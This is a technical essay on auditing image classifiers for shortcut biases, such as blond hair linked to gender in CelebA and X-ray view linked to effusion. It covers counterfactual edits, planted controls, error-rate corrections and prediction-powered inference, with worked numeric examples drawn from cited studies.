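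The researchers planted a shortcut in a classifier to confirm that the method could find it. They added 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier to that of a smiling classifier, and used the sum as the base classifier. On the example image they show, the relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.01 with the original smiling classifier and 0.97 with the altered one, and the edit for the altered one also visibly changed the eyebrows. This was an easy case, because they detected the shortcut with the same arched-eyebrows classifier they had used to create it.

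The researchers then compared forty classifiers trained on CelebA. "Big nose" and "male" were strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions, but their relative change was low, which led the researchers to conclude that the classifier doesn't use this correlation. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were weakly correlated but had a high relative change, so the researchers concluded that the classifier had created this link.

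The conclusion about "big nose" and "male" needs some caution, because the output for "male" hardly moves in most of these tests. In a table of thirteen classifiers, only "wearing lipstick" (−0.41) and "young" (0.38) changed it noticeably when used as the base. The other ten changed it by at most 0.08 in either direction. One possible reason is that a probability near 0 or 1 changes little even when f(x), the number it is computed from, changes a lot. If f(x) falls from 8 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing values of f(x) instead of probabilities.

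The results for blond hair show the same difficulty. Cohen and colleagues used 1,024 CelebA test images to compare an ordinary network with one trained by GroupDRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of minimising the loss in the worst group. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random blond image above a random non-blond one, on images that go against the usual correlation.

| Classifier for blond hair | Relative change, "male" | AUC |
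|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.052 | 0.91 |
| GroupDRO | 0.025 | 0.95 |

The classifier improved and the relative change moved closer to zero, as it should. But the ordinary network's value was already small, at −0.052. If that network resembles the one that recognised only 41.1% of blond men, a value this small can accompany a serious bias. The method can help compare two versions of a model, but a value near zero is not enough to show that a checker is free of serious bias.

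The paper describes two ways a flawed second classifier can make the method misleading. In one, two classifiers look aligned because they share a shortcut. The paper's example is a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both lower their output when they detect a beach. An edit that adds a beach lowers both outputs, although it has nothing to do with cows or chickens. In a face audit, a target model and a checker that both infer blond hair from the face would respond to the same edits, and the auditor might take their agreement as proof that both recognise hair. The researchers suggest using several classifiers for the same concept, trained on different datasets.

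The other failure is a missed dependence. Suppose the cow classifier relies entirely on the beach, while a beach classifier relies entirely on cows. The edit changes the beach, but the beach classifier's output doesn't change, so the relative change is zero. The same can happen with faces if the target model infers blond hair from a feminine face and the gender checker identifies women by their blond hair. The edit makes the face more masculine but leaves the hair blond, so the gender checker still outputs "woman" and the audit produces a false pass. A person looking at the edited images would notice the new face at once, and the researchers recommend inspecting the images this way and trying checkers trained on other data. The autoencoder can also hide a dependence if it can't depict the relevant feature.

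### Planted controls

An audit can go wrong even if each part seems to work. To test the whole procedure, the auditor trains several target models on data with different, known amounts of bias and audits them all. The procedure fails the test if the measured bias doesn't rise with the bias in the training data.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) did this with chest X-rays in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. Their target models had to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The possible shortcut was the view, which is usually from behind (PA) for patients who can stand and from the front (AP) for less mobile patients. The researchers built ten training sets, each with a stronger link between view and effusion than the last. In the least biased set, 9.9% of AP images and 17.9% of PA images showed effusion. In the most biased, the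 figures were 0.6% and 81.0%.

They then used an image generator called RadCF to turn each AP test image into a PA image and vice versa, and counted how often the target model changed its answer about effusion. The share of changed answers rose from 11% at the lowest bias level to 47% at the highest, and closely followed the order of the ten levels, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 is perfect). The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and would not have revealed the cause.

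A model might change its answer simply because an edited image looks odd. The researchers therefore also flipped the original images, shifted them slightly and altered their colours, none of which changes the view. The rate of changed answers in this control stayed flat across the ten levels, so general sensitivity to altered images doesn't explain the rise. Because this control didn't use the generator, it can't measure how many changes came from defects in the generated images. An auditor can estimate that number by passing each image through the generator without requesting any change.

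The researchers also tried to remove the shortcut by adding view-flipped images to the training data. They made these images with one version of their generator and audited the result with another. Had they used the same version for both, the target model might have learned to give consistent answers on that generator's images while still relying on the shortcut. At the strongest bias, models trained with the added images changed their answers on 11.5% of images, compared with 59.3% for models trained without them. The two generators are variants of one method and may share some defects, so an unrelated generator would be a stricter test. The 59.3% figure also varied by about 20 points between training runs, so it would be better to train several models at each level of bias.

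Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) ran a similar control on CelebA in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. Their target models predicted age, and smiling was the planted shortcut. In the three training sets, 100%, 75% and 50% of the people in one age class were smiling. The researchers added or removed smiles in the test images and found that the average absolute change in predicted probability was 0.32, 0.17 and 0.14, respectively. This measure ranks the models correctly, but the score for the model trained on balanced data is still well above zero and hard to distinguish from the score for the 75% model.

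The direction of the changes is more informative. Let s be the effect of the smile on the prediction, and a the amount by which any edit lowers it, whichever way the smile changes. Removing a smile then lowers the prediction by a + s, and adding one lowers it by a − s. Half the difference between the two is s. Applied to the paper's figures, this gives:

| Smiling in one age class | Fall when the smile is removed | Fall when a smile is added | Effect of the smile (s) |
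|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | −0.27 | 0.315 |
| 75% | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.110 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.025 |

The three models are now clearly separated, and the balanced one is close to zero. The calculation assumes that adding a smile has the same side effect as removing one, which may not be quite true. Weng and colleagues warn that their method needs an unbiased smile classifier to guide the edits, since a biased one could lead the generator to change a person's apparent age along with the smile.

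For blond hair, an auditor could train target models on subsets of CelebA with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, varying the share of men among the blond ones. The auditor can't infer each model's bias from its training data alone, because balanced data can still leave part of the shortcut in place. The auditor should therefore measure each model's recall on a set of hand-labelled photographs and check whether the audit ranks the models in the same order.

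That comparison must use the same checker that will evaluate the real target model. Suppose four control models all recognise 90% of blond women but differ in the share of blond men they recognise. As in the first worked example, the checker recognises 95% of blond women and 55% of blond men, with no false positives. Its errors overlap with the models' as much as possible, so of any two networks, the one with higher recall recognises everyone the other does.

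| True recall, men | True gap | Gap measured with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 points | −5.3 points |
| 65% | 25 points | −5.3 points |
| 50% | 40 points | 3.8 points |
| 35% | 55 points | 31.1 points |

If the auditor ran the controls with human labels, the gaps would be in the right order and the procedure would seem sound. With the checker's labels, the first two models are indistinguishable, the third would pass with a tolerance of five points, and only the most biased model stands out. The auditor would discover this only by running the controls with the checker.

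The choice of checker also affects the measured success rate, even when the ranking is right. Xing and colleagues used six public classifiers to measure how often several generators succeeded in adding or removing effusion. The classifiers ranked the generators in nearly the same order, but the success rate for RadCF ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% on the same images. An auditor therefore can't set a pass mark using controls scored by one checker and apply it to results from another.

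Xing and colleagues also kept their effusion checkers from learning the link between view and effusion, by training one only on PA images and another only on AP images. Within each set the view is constant, so it can't help predict effusion. An auditor whose hair-colour checker fails these tests could likewise train one checker on men and another on women. The checker for men would still have only 1,387 blond examples to learn from in CelebA, and the auditor would have to repeat the tests on it.

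## Correcting the audit with a sample of independently labelled images

Once an auditor has measured a checker's error rates, the simplest correction is to run the earlier formula for the reported share backwards. With r for the checker's recall and f for its rate of false positives, the true share is

b = (reported share − f) / (r − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, applied it to image generators under the name CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement).

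To test the correction, they needed generated faces whose true labels they knew. Paid online workers labelled about 9,000 faces from each of two generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, for gender and black hair. By these labels, 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces were women. The researchers then measured the same share with a ResNet-18 gender classifier. On real validation photographs it recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, about 97% on average, so r = 0.947 and f = 0.017 for the label "woman". They ran it on 30 batches of 400 generated faces, and on average it labelled 61.0% of them women. The corrected share is

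(0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638.

The uncorrected figure was 3.2 points too low, or 4.98% of the true share. The correction reduced the error to 0.4 points, or 0.62%. The true value was outside the uncorrected 95% interval (60.2% to 61.8%) but inside the corrected one (62.9% to 64.6%). Across four classifiers, the average error fell from 8.68% to 0.90%.

Average accuracy was again a poor predictor of the size of the error. Two classifiers for black hair were both 88% accurate, but one understated the share of black-haired people by 6.84% and the other by 11.98%. The second missed more of the people with black hair, who were the majority.

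The correction assumes that error rates measured on real photographs also hold for generated faces. Teo and colleagues found the two sets of rates close, but their generators had learned from the same kind of celebrity photograph that they used for validation. The assumption fails for the generated faces that Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) studied in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*. They averaged the outputs of four networks to rate each face's attractiveness as low, medium or high. On real photographs that people had rated medium or high, the networks gave a low rating to 8.4% of the men and 9.4% of the women. On faces generated from neutral prompts, they gave a low rating to only 3.4%. This is below both false-positive rates, so the formula would return a negative share of low-attractiveness faces if it used the error rates from the photographs.

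### One correction for everyone, or one for each group

CLEAM also assumes that the error rates don't vary with other attributes. The checker in the generator example violates this assumption. Its recall is 95% for women and 55% for men, and its false-positive rates are 5% for women and 1% for men. The developer's adjusted generator passed the check, although it made 50% of the women and 91% of the men blond.

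Suppose the auditor measures pooled error rates on a set with equal numbers from all four groups, which gives r = 75% and f = 3%. The table compares correcting both figures with these rates and correcting each with its own group's rates:

| | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's figure | 50% | 50% |
| Pooled correction | 65% | 65% |
| Group-specific correction | 50% | 91% |
| True share | 50% | 91% |

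The pooled correction applies the same formula to the measured rates for women and men, which are equal, so the corrected rates are equal too and the false pass remains. Measuring the pooled rates more precisely would not help. The pooled correction can also make a false alarm worse, because it multiplies every measured gap by 1/(r − f). Before the adjustment, when the generator made half of each gender blond, the checker reported 50% for women and 28% for men. The pooled correction changes these figures to 65% and 35%, widening the false gap from 22 points to 31.

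*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the same mistake in tests where one language model judges the answers of others. On a set of biology questions, correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates reversed their order, with apparent confidence. For one of the judges, r − f was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Fiedler recommends reporting r − f for each model and the difference between them. Sharing the rates requires a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, but that isn't sufficient, because a small sample can hide a real difference. In the hair example, r − f is 0.90 for women and 0.54 for men, which rules out a pooled correction.

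Group-specific correction needs reliable gender labels. Suppose the adjusted generator has produced 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the network that labels gender mistakes 200 of the men for women, all of them men whose hair the checker correctly marks as blond. The checker then marks as blond 300 of the 800 images labelled men and 700 of the 1,200 labelled women. The corrected shares are 68% for men and 59% for women, so a true gap of 41 points appears as 8.

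Teo and colleagues extend the correction to attributes with more than two values by replacing the single division with a system of linear equations. An auditor could treat the four combinations of hair colour and gender as four values of a single attribute and correct both labels at once. That requires knowing how often the checkers give each of the four labels to blond men and to each of the other three groups.

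The size of the smallest group limits the precision of the correction. When recall for blond men is measured on the 180 photographs in CelebA's test split, a result of 55% has a 95% interval from 48% to 62%. The corrected share of blond men could then range from 80% to more than 100%. CLEAM's interval omits this uncertainty because it treats the error rates as exactly known. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the standard error of the corrected figure grows like 1/(r − f), so small inaccuracies in the measured error rates have a larger effect when the checker is weak.

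### Why error rates alone cannot repair the recall audit

In the first worked example, the checker recognised the 500 blond men whom the target model found and only 50 of the 500 it missed, so the target model's measured recall was 91% instead of 50%. If the auditor learns that the checker's recall for blond men is exactly 55% and that it has no false positives, dividing the 550 men it recognised by 0.55 gives the correct total of 1,000.

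But recall also depends on how many of these men the target model found. The checker marks all 500 of the men that the target model marked as blond, and dividing by 0.55 gives 909 blond men, which is impossible in a set of 500 photographs. The checker also marks 50 of the 500 men that the target model did not mark, and the same division turns these into 91. The corrected recall is 909/(909 + 91) = 91%, the same as before, because the division scales the numerator and denominator equally.

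The 55% figure is an average over two groups of men. The checker recognises all of the men the target model finds but only 10% of those it misses. Correcting each group with its own rate gives 500/1.0 = 500 men found and 50/0.1 = 500 missed, so the true recall is 50%. The auditor can only learn these rates by obtaining reference labels for images that the target model has also classified. In this example, the impossible count of 909 shows that something is wrong, but if the errors overlapped less, recall would still be distorted without any count being impossible.

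### Adding the checker's average error

Another method estimates the checker's average error directly, on the images under audit. The auditor draws a random sample of them, has people label it, and computes

estimate = checker's share in all images + average of (reference label − checker's label) in the sample,

with 1 for "blond" and 0 for "not blond". For the men from the adjusted generator, the checker's share is 50%. In a random sample of 400, people would label about 363 blond and the checker about 200. The average difference is 163/400, or 41 points, and the estimate is 91%.

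Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general framework. For a share, the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(s²/n + t²/N),

where n is the number of labelled images, N the number of others, s² the variance of the checker's error and t² the variance of its labels. N is usually so large that s²/n determines the width. The method makes no assumption about the checker's accuracy or about which images it gets wrong, so errors shared with the target model don't bias it. It does require that the labelled images are a random sample from the same population as the rest, and that the checker did not learn from them.

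When the checker is poor, *Prediction-Powered Inference* can give a wider interval than the labelled sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) refines the method to address this. It takes the share in the labelled sample and adds λ times the difference between the checker's share in all images and its share in the sample. The method chooses λ from the data. Setting λ to 0 ignores the checker, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimator.

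For the adjusted generator, the margins of error with 400 labelled images of each gender work out as follows, if the number of unlabelled images is very large:

| Method | Women (true share 50%) | Men (true share 91%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.9 points | ±2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.2 | ±4.8 |
| PPI++ | ±2.1 | ±2.7 |
| Group-specific error rates, from the same 400 labels | ±2.4 | ±8.6 |

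The checker more than halves the margin for women but contributes almost nothing for men, where an auditor who used the original estimator would have done better to discard the checker's labels. The last row fits a known result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than correction by error rates. It also shows that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance possible without further assumptions.

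An advantage of correcting by error rates is that the labelled images can have a different share of blond people from the images under audit. Suppose the auditor instead estimates the checker's average error on men from CelebA's test split, 2.3% of whom are blond. The checker misses 45% of the blond men and wrongly marks 1% of the rest as blond, so the errors nearly cancel out and the average error is under 0.1 percentage points. Adding that to the generator's 50% leaves the false pass in place. The error rates from the same photographs would give the right answer, provided they also hold for generated faces. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports a similar contrast when the share of positive cases in the labelled set was changed. The bias of error-rate correction averaged less than 0.007, while a method that learned from that set how to adjust the judge's scores was off by up to 0.14.

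Some auditors will want to use the same labelled images both to train the checker and to estimate its errors. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a method that divides the labelled images into parts. For each part, it trains a checker on the other parts and estimates that checker's errors on the part left out. They found this method consistently more powerful than setting aside a fraction of the labels for training.

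### Where to spend the labels

For recall, the auditor needs two shares: the images that show blond hair, and the images that show blond hair and that the target model marks as blond. One random sample can correct both. Suppose there are 10,000 men, of whom 1,000 are blond, and the two networks behave as in the first worked example:

| Marked as blond by | Men | Truly blond |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks | 500 | 500 |
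| Only the checker | 50 | 50 |
| Neither | 9,450 | 450 |

Sending people only the images on which the networks disagree would not correct the audit in this example, because the networks agree on all 450 blond men who cause the false pass. At least one network must be wrong on each image where they disagree, but people would look at those 50 photographs, confirm that the checker was right each time, and leave measured recall at 91%.

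A random sample of 400 of the 9,450 images would contain about 19 blond men, or 4.75%. Scaled up to all 9,450, this gives about 449 missed blond men and a recall of 500/(550 + 449) = 50%. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 250 to 640, which puts recall between about 42% and 62%. This calculation assumes the 550 positive labels are correct, so the auditor should also have people check some of those.

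Other ways of spending the 400 labels compare as follows:

| Labelled images | What the auditor computes | Range for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 400 from all 10,000 | Recall among the 40 or so blond men in the sample | 35% to 65% |
| 400 from all 10,000 | Checker's figures plus their average errors | 42% to 63% |
| 400 from the 9,450 | Checker's positives plus estimated misses | 42% to 62% |

Restricting the sample to the agreed negatives hardly narrows the range, because they make up 94.5% of the images, but leaving them out would be a large mistake. An auditor can sample more heavily among images that the checker scored near its threshold, as long as every image has some chance of selection and each label is weighted by the inverse of that chance. Sampling only the borderline images would miss the blond men whom both networks confidently reject.

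The auditor needs the same estimate for women. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 women are blond, the target model finds 900 of them, and the checker recognises those and 50 others. The checker then labels 9,050 women as not blond, of whom 50 are blond. A random sample of 400 from that group would contain about two blond women, which puts the target model's recall for women between roughly 81% and 94%. The bottom of that range is still 19 points above the top of the men's, so 800 labels are enough to show that the checker's estimate of a 3.8-point gap is too low, but not to measure the gap precisely. Estimating men's recall to within about five points would take about 1,300 labels for men alone.

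Rarer groups need more labels. Suppose a set of new photographs has the same proportions as CelebA's test split, where 180 of 7,715 men are blond. If the target model identifies 74 of the blond men and the checker identifies those and 25 more, a random sample of 400 of the remaining men would contain only about four who are blond. With so few, the range for the target model's recall would be wide, from about 25% to 62%.

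Annotators' mistakes also matter more when the attribute is rare. If they wrongly label 1% of non-blond men as blond, the sample of 400 from the earlier example will appear to contain 23 blond men instead of 19, and estimated recall will fall from 50% to 46%. A second person can prevent most of this error by reviewing the 23 photographs labelled blond.

### When a disparity is too large to be an error

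Auditors who have no independently labelled sample sometimes argue that ordinary classifier errors could not produce a disparity as large as the one they found. Wei and colleagues, for example, used eight text-to-image models to generate 56,000 faces, from a neutral prompt and from prompts naming six emotions, and labelled gender, race and age with FairFace. With the neutral prompt, young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average and were absent from four models' output. A generator that matched the world's population on each attribute separately, with no correlation between them, would produce 5.27%. Wei and colleagues argue that only coordinated errors in gender, race and age could explain the shortfall, and that FairFace's accuracies of 97%, 90% and 73% on these attributes give little reason to expect such errors.

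FairFace's errors would explain the whole shortfall only if it recognised just 1.3/5.27, or 25%, of the young Black women. If its errors on the three attributes were independent and no more common in this group than on average, it would recognise 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.73 = 64%. The reported share would then be about 3.4%, still well above 1.3%.

However, the average accuracies don't establish that recall in this group is close to 64%. Missing three quarters of a group that makes up 5.27% of the faces lowers overall accuracy by only four points. Shortcuts also produce coordinated errors. Sagawa and colleagues' baseline network was 94.8% accurate but recognised only 41.1% of blond men. If a generator made half of its men blond, a classifier with that recall and no false positives would label only about a fifth of the men blond.

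The argument is much stronger for the effect of emotions. FairFace labelled 57.6% of the faces as men under the neutral prompt and 95.4% under the prompt for anger. If the true share of men had stayed the same, 42.4% of the angry faces would be women, and FairFace would have correctly labelled only 11% of them. Wei and colleagues tested FairFace on 4,000 generated faces for each emotion, with prompts that named the gender, and it recognised at least 97% of the women. Such prompts probably produce faces that are easier to classify. But even if FairFace recognised only 88.3% of women, the rate Lyu and colleagues measured when prompts left gender open, at most 5.2% of the angry faces would be women.

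The same check works for other audits. Dividing a group's reported share by the classifier's lowest plausible recall for that group, on that kind of image, gives an upper limit on the true share. If the disparity remains at that limit, the classifier's failure to detect some members of the group can't explain it.

The argument can only help show that a reported disparity is not a false alarm. The recall audit measured a gap of only 3.8 points, so there was no large disparity to explain. An auditor who finds a gap that small still needs reference labels for a sample of the images that both networks classify as "not blond".

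## Judging edited images with an attribute classifier

An auditor tests an image editor by running an attribute classifier on each photograph before and after the edit, to see whether the intended attribute changed and the others stayed the same. Researchers who work on counterfactual images often call this classifier an oracle and treat its predictions as correct.

Comparing the classifier's labels for the original and edited photographs removes some errors. If it labels a man as a woman in both, the comparison still correctly shows that his gender didn't change. The damaging errors are those that the edit triggers, and a shortcut produces this kind of error.

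### How a shortcut affects both answers

Suppose that the outputs of two checkers trained on CelebA depend on only two quantities. The lightness of the hair, h, runs from 0 (black) to 1 (platinum). The femininity of the face, m, also runs from 0 to 1 and includes make-up. Before conversion to probabilities, the outputs are

"blond": 6h + 3m − 5, and "woman": 5h + m − 3.6.

The original photograph shows a man with light brown hair (h = 0.5, m = 0). The edit should make his hair blond (h = 0.8) and leave his face alone. These invented figures give the following results:

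| Edit | h | m | Probability of "blond" | Probability of "woman" | What the checkers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 12% | 25% | A man who is not blond |
| Face only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 60% | 43% | Hair changed, gender kept |
| Hair only | 0.8 | 0 | 45% | 60% | Hair not changed, gender changed |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% | 77% | Both changed |

The second edit only softens the face and adds make-up, yet the checkers score it as a perfect change of hair colour. The third edit, which is correct, fails both checks. An auditor who ranked editors by these scores would rank one that puts make-up on men above one that lightens their hair.

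Real networks make both kinds of mistake. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA's blond label and edited photographs until its prediction changed. Some edits changed the hair colour, but others changed how male or female the person looked, for instance by adding a beard, and the network stopped classifying the person as blond. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, also edited photographs to change the prediction of a gender classifier trained on CelebA, and in two of their examples removing a woman's make-up was enough. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but an auditor who used either network as a checker would misjudge such edits.

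### Counting changed attributes

Both of these papers are about counterfactual explanations, which are edited images that change a classifier's decision and so show which features the decision depends on. Ideally, each edit changes little else. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) introduced DiVE in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*. DiVE compresses a face into a latent vector and searches for several different small changes to it that each flip the target model's answer. To measure what else an edit had changed, they counted the attributes for which an oracle's answer differed before and after the edit.

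For a target model that predicts the label Young, the best version of DiVE changed 4.58 attributes on average, compared with 6.92 for xGEM+ and 3.74 for Progressive Exaggeration, two earlier methods. The count depends partly on which attributes CelebA labels. It leaves out changes to the background, but turning a man into a woman can count as several changes because CelebA has separate labels for gender, lipstick, heavy make-up, beards and moustaches.

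Rodríguez and colleagues also used the oracle to decide which explanations were useful. A developer learns little about a smile classifier from an edit that makes someone smile, so they called such an edit trivial. They counted an explanation as successful if the edit changed the target model's prediction but not the oracle's. For a blond-hair classifier, an edit that adds make-up would succeed if the target model's prediction changed to "blond" while the oracle's stayed "not blond". If the oracle had the same shortcut, its prediction would change too, and the edit that exposed the shortcut would count as trivial. The score can therefore reveal a shortcut only if the oracle doesn't share it.

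Rodríguez and colleagues tried to avoid shared biases by building the oracle on a network trained for face recognition on VGGFace2, a different collection of photographs. They argued that this network was less likely to have the target model's biases because it had learned a different task from about ten times as much data. But a face-recognition network has no outputs for smiles or hair colour, so Jeanneret and colleagues, who used DiVE's published code for their own comparison, fine-tuned it on CelebA to add them. As with the pretrained checkers discussed earlier, the fine-tuning data can reintroduce the bias.

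Rodríguez and colleagues also compared the oracle with people. Twenty participants looked at edited images and judged whether the target attribute was present. Their answers correlated weakly with the oracle's, though better than chance, with coefficients from 0.17 to 0.37 depending on the editing method. The share of non-trivial explanations was 38.4% for xGEM+ and 41.9% for the best version of DiVE based on the participants' answers, and 18.6% and 51.1% based on the oracle's. DiVE's lead was much smaller when people did the judging, although the comparison is inexact because the oracle's figures cover only the label Young and the human study covered many attributes.

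As a control, the researchers also trained one smile classifier on data in which the men smiled and the women didn't, and another on data without this bias. When DiVE edited faces to change the classifier's output to "smiling", the oracle's gender label changed in 22% of cases for the biased classifier and 10% for the unbiased one. For edits in the other direction, the figures were 36% and 7%. This test can detect a strong bias towards one known attribute, as long as the oracle recognises gender without relying on the smile.

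### Correlation Difference

Jeanneret and colleagues' method, DiME, edits a photograph by adding noise and then removing it step by step with a diffusion model, while steering the result towards the opposite answer from the target model. When the edits targeted smiles, DiME changed 3.72 attributes on average, compared with 4.63 for another method, DiVE. They had rerun DiVE with more search steps because its original settings changed the target model's answer in only 44.6% of cases.

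They still doubted that this comparison meant much. Treating a classifier trained on CelebA as an oracle assumes that the dataset's attributes aren't entangled, but many are correlated. A low count can also be misleading. If a smile classifier relies partly on make-up, a good explanation should change the make-up. A method that only edits the mouth will get a lower count and hide the shortcut.

Their alternative, Correlation Difference, compares the changes an editor makes with the correlations in the dataset. For an edit aimed at attribute q, let M(x) be the edited version of image x and O_a the oracle's answer for attribute a, either 1 or 0. The change in a is

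δ_a(x) = O_a(M(x)) − O_a(x),

which is 1 if the attribute appears, −1 if it disappears and 0 if the answer stays the same. Let c_qa be the correlation between the two attributes in CelebA's labels, and c′_qa the correlation between δ_q and δ_a over all successful edits. Then

Correlation Difference = Σ_a |c_qa − c′_qa|,

and a lower value is better. DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE 2.36. DiME's lead was 20% on the number of attributes changed but less than 3% on the new measure, and Jeanneret and colleagues concluded that the count had exaggerated it.

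The new measure addresses the objection that fewer changes aren't always better, but it still relies on the oracle to detect every change, and the oracle may have learned the dataset's correlations.

It also rewards the wrong behaviour if an auditor uses it to test for decorrelation. Suppose that half of the edits make dark hair blond and the other half do the reverse, and that the oracle registers every change of hair colour. In a share s of the edits, its gender answer changes too, always pairing "blond" with "woman". Then δ for blond hair is 1 or −1, δ for Male has the opposite sign in a share s of cases and is 0 in the rest, and their correlation is

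−s / √s = −√s.

In CelebA's training labels, the correlation between blond hair and Male is about −0.31. The gender term is therefore zero, its best value, when s = 0.31², or about 10%. An editor that never changes anyone's gender has no correlation to measure and, if that counts as zero, gets a penalty of 0.31. This may be reasonable for explaining a classifier known to have learned CelebA's correlations, but it penalizes an editor for separating hair from gender. The score also doesn't distinguish an editor that changes gender in 10% of its edits from one that never does but whose blond hair misleads the oracle in 10% of cases.

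### Effectiveness and attribute dependency

Some image editors are meant to change more than one attribute. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou et al., 2024) compares generators that follow a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which others. If gender influences beards in the graph, turning a man into a woman should also remove his beard. An edit that left the beard in place would be a mistake, even though it would pass a test that requires all other attributes to stay the same. An auditor therefore has to decide which changes are legitimate before scoring edits.

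The effectiveness score uses a separate classifier for each attribute and compares its prediction on the edited image with the value the attribute should now have. For yes-or-no attributes, the result is an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of "yes" predictions that are correct and equals 1 if there are no mistakes. The score for the edited attribute shows whether the intended change happened, and the other scores show whether the remaining attributes have the correct values.

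For many attributes, CelebA has far more examples of one answer than the other, so Melistas and colleagues trained these classifiers on batches with equal numbers of both. Doing this for blond hair would make a classifier more likely to answer "blond", but it wouldn't remove the link between blond hair and gender. With equal numbers of blond and non-blond people drawn from CelebA's training split, about 65% of the women and 11% of the men would be blond. The odds that a woman is blond would still be about 15 times those for a man, as in the full split.

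Each classifier also receives the values of any attributes downstream in the graph from the one it predicts. If gender influences beards in the graph, the gender classifier receives both the image and a value for whether the person should have a beard. It can then partly infer gender from that value, even if the edit has changed the face in some other way.

The results for beards show how hard the score can be to interpret. The beard classifier had an F1 of 0.972 on real validation photographs, but after edits to the beard itself, the three generators scored 0.441, 0.296 and 0.233. The generators may have failed to add or remove beards. Such edits can also produce bearded women, who are very rare in the CelebA images used to train the classifier, so it may have mislabeled some successful edits. People would have to look at the images to tell these errors apart. Melistas and colleagues acknowledge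 that they assume the classifiers work as desired.

Yes-or-no answers miss partial changes. In the first example, the face-only edit raised the probability of "woman" from 25% to 43% but didn't change the answer. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2021), a paper on controlling StyleGAN2, proposed a finer measure called attribute dependency. Attribute dependency is how far a classifier's outputs for other attributes move when an edit shifts the output for the intended attribute by a given amount. It uses the outputs before they are converted to probabilities and divides each by its typical spread to make them comparable.

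This measure is sensitive enough to register the face-only edit, but it would still rank the edits wrongly because the classifiers respond to the wrong features. The hair-only edit raises the "blond" output by 1.8 and the "woman" output by 1.5, a ratio of 0.83. The face-only edit raises them by 2.4 and 0.8, a ratio of 0.33. If both outputs have the same spread, the face-only edit appears to be the cleaner change of hair colour, even though it doesn't change the hair.

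### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues used an entangled oracle for one dataset and a much better one for another. For CelebA, they took the forty outputs of a network trained on the dataset as the true factors behind each image. One of their scores measures whether two explanations of the same decision differ. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the forty outputs caused by the two edits, the score is

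diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂),

where the cosine is 1 if both edits move the outputs in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated.

Suppose one edit darkens a blond person's hair and the other adds a beard, and we look only at the outputs for "blond" and "male". With an oracle that lacks the shortcut, the changes might be (−4, 0) and (0, 4), which gives a diversity of 1. With an oracle that links the two attributes, they might be (−4, 2) and (−2, 4). The cosine is then 16/20 = 0.8 and the diversity only 0.2, so two quite different explanations look nearly the same. The paper's own method scored 75.5% for blond hair, and the three others scored between 39.2% and 51.9%. The lead is large, but every figure depends partly on how the oracle separates hair from gender.

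For microscope images of tissue, the researchers trained the target model on data in which all the tumours came from one hospital and all the healthy samples from another. They trained the oracle to recognise both the tumour and the hospital on the full dataset, which lacks this correlation. Training therefore didn't reward the oracle for using one as a cue for the other, so it can detect an edit that changes the hospital's visual style but not the tissue. It has only these two outputs, so it can't detect other changes, such as in the thickness of the sample. CelebA has no larger, uncorrelated version, so an auditor would have to build one from balanced groups or other photographs.

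In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (July 2026) tried to add beards to images of women while keeping them women, a combination that CelebA almost never contains. According to an external classifier, an earlier method called L-DVCE succeeded in 74.83% of cases and their own method, C-VCE, in 1.27%. In the paper's example images, L-DVCE pastes facial hair onto women's faces, with visible flaws, and C-VCE adds no beard.

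The paper doesn't say what data the classifier learned from, and a CelebA classifier may well overlook beards on women. But if it gave no false positives, it recognised at least 74.83% of the beards in L-DVCE's images. With the same recall on C-VCE's images, at most 1.27/74.83, or 1.7%, of the women in them would have beards. C-VCE's beards could be fainter and harder to recognise, but the gap is too large for a modest difference in recall to explain.

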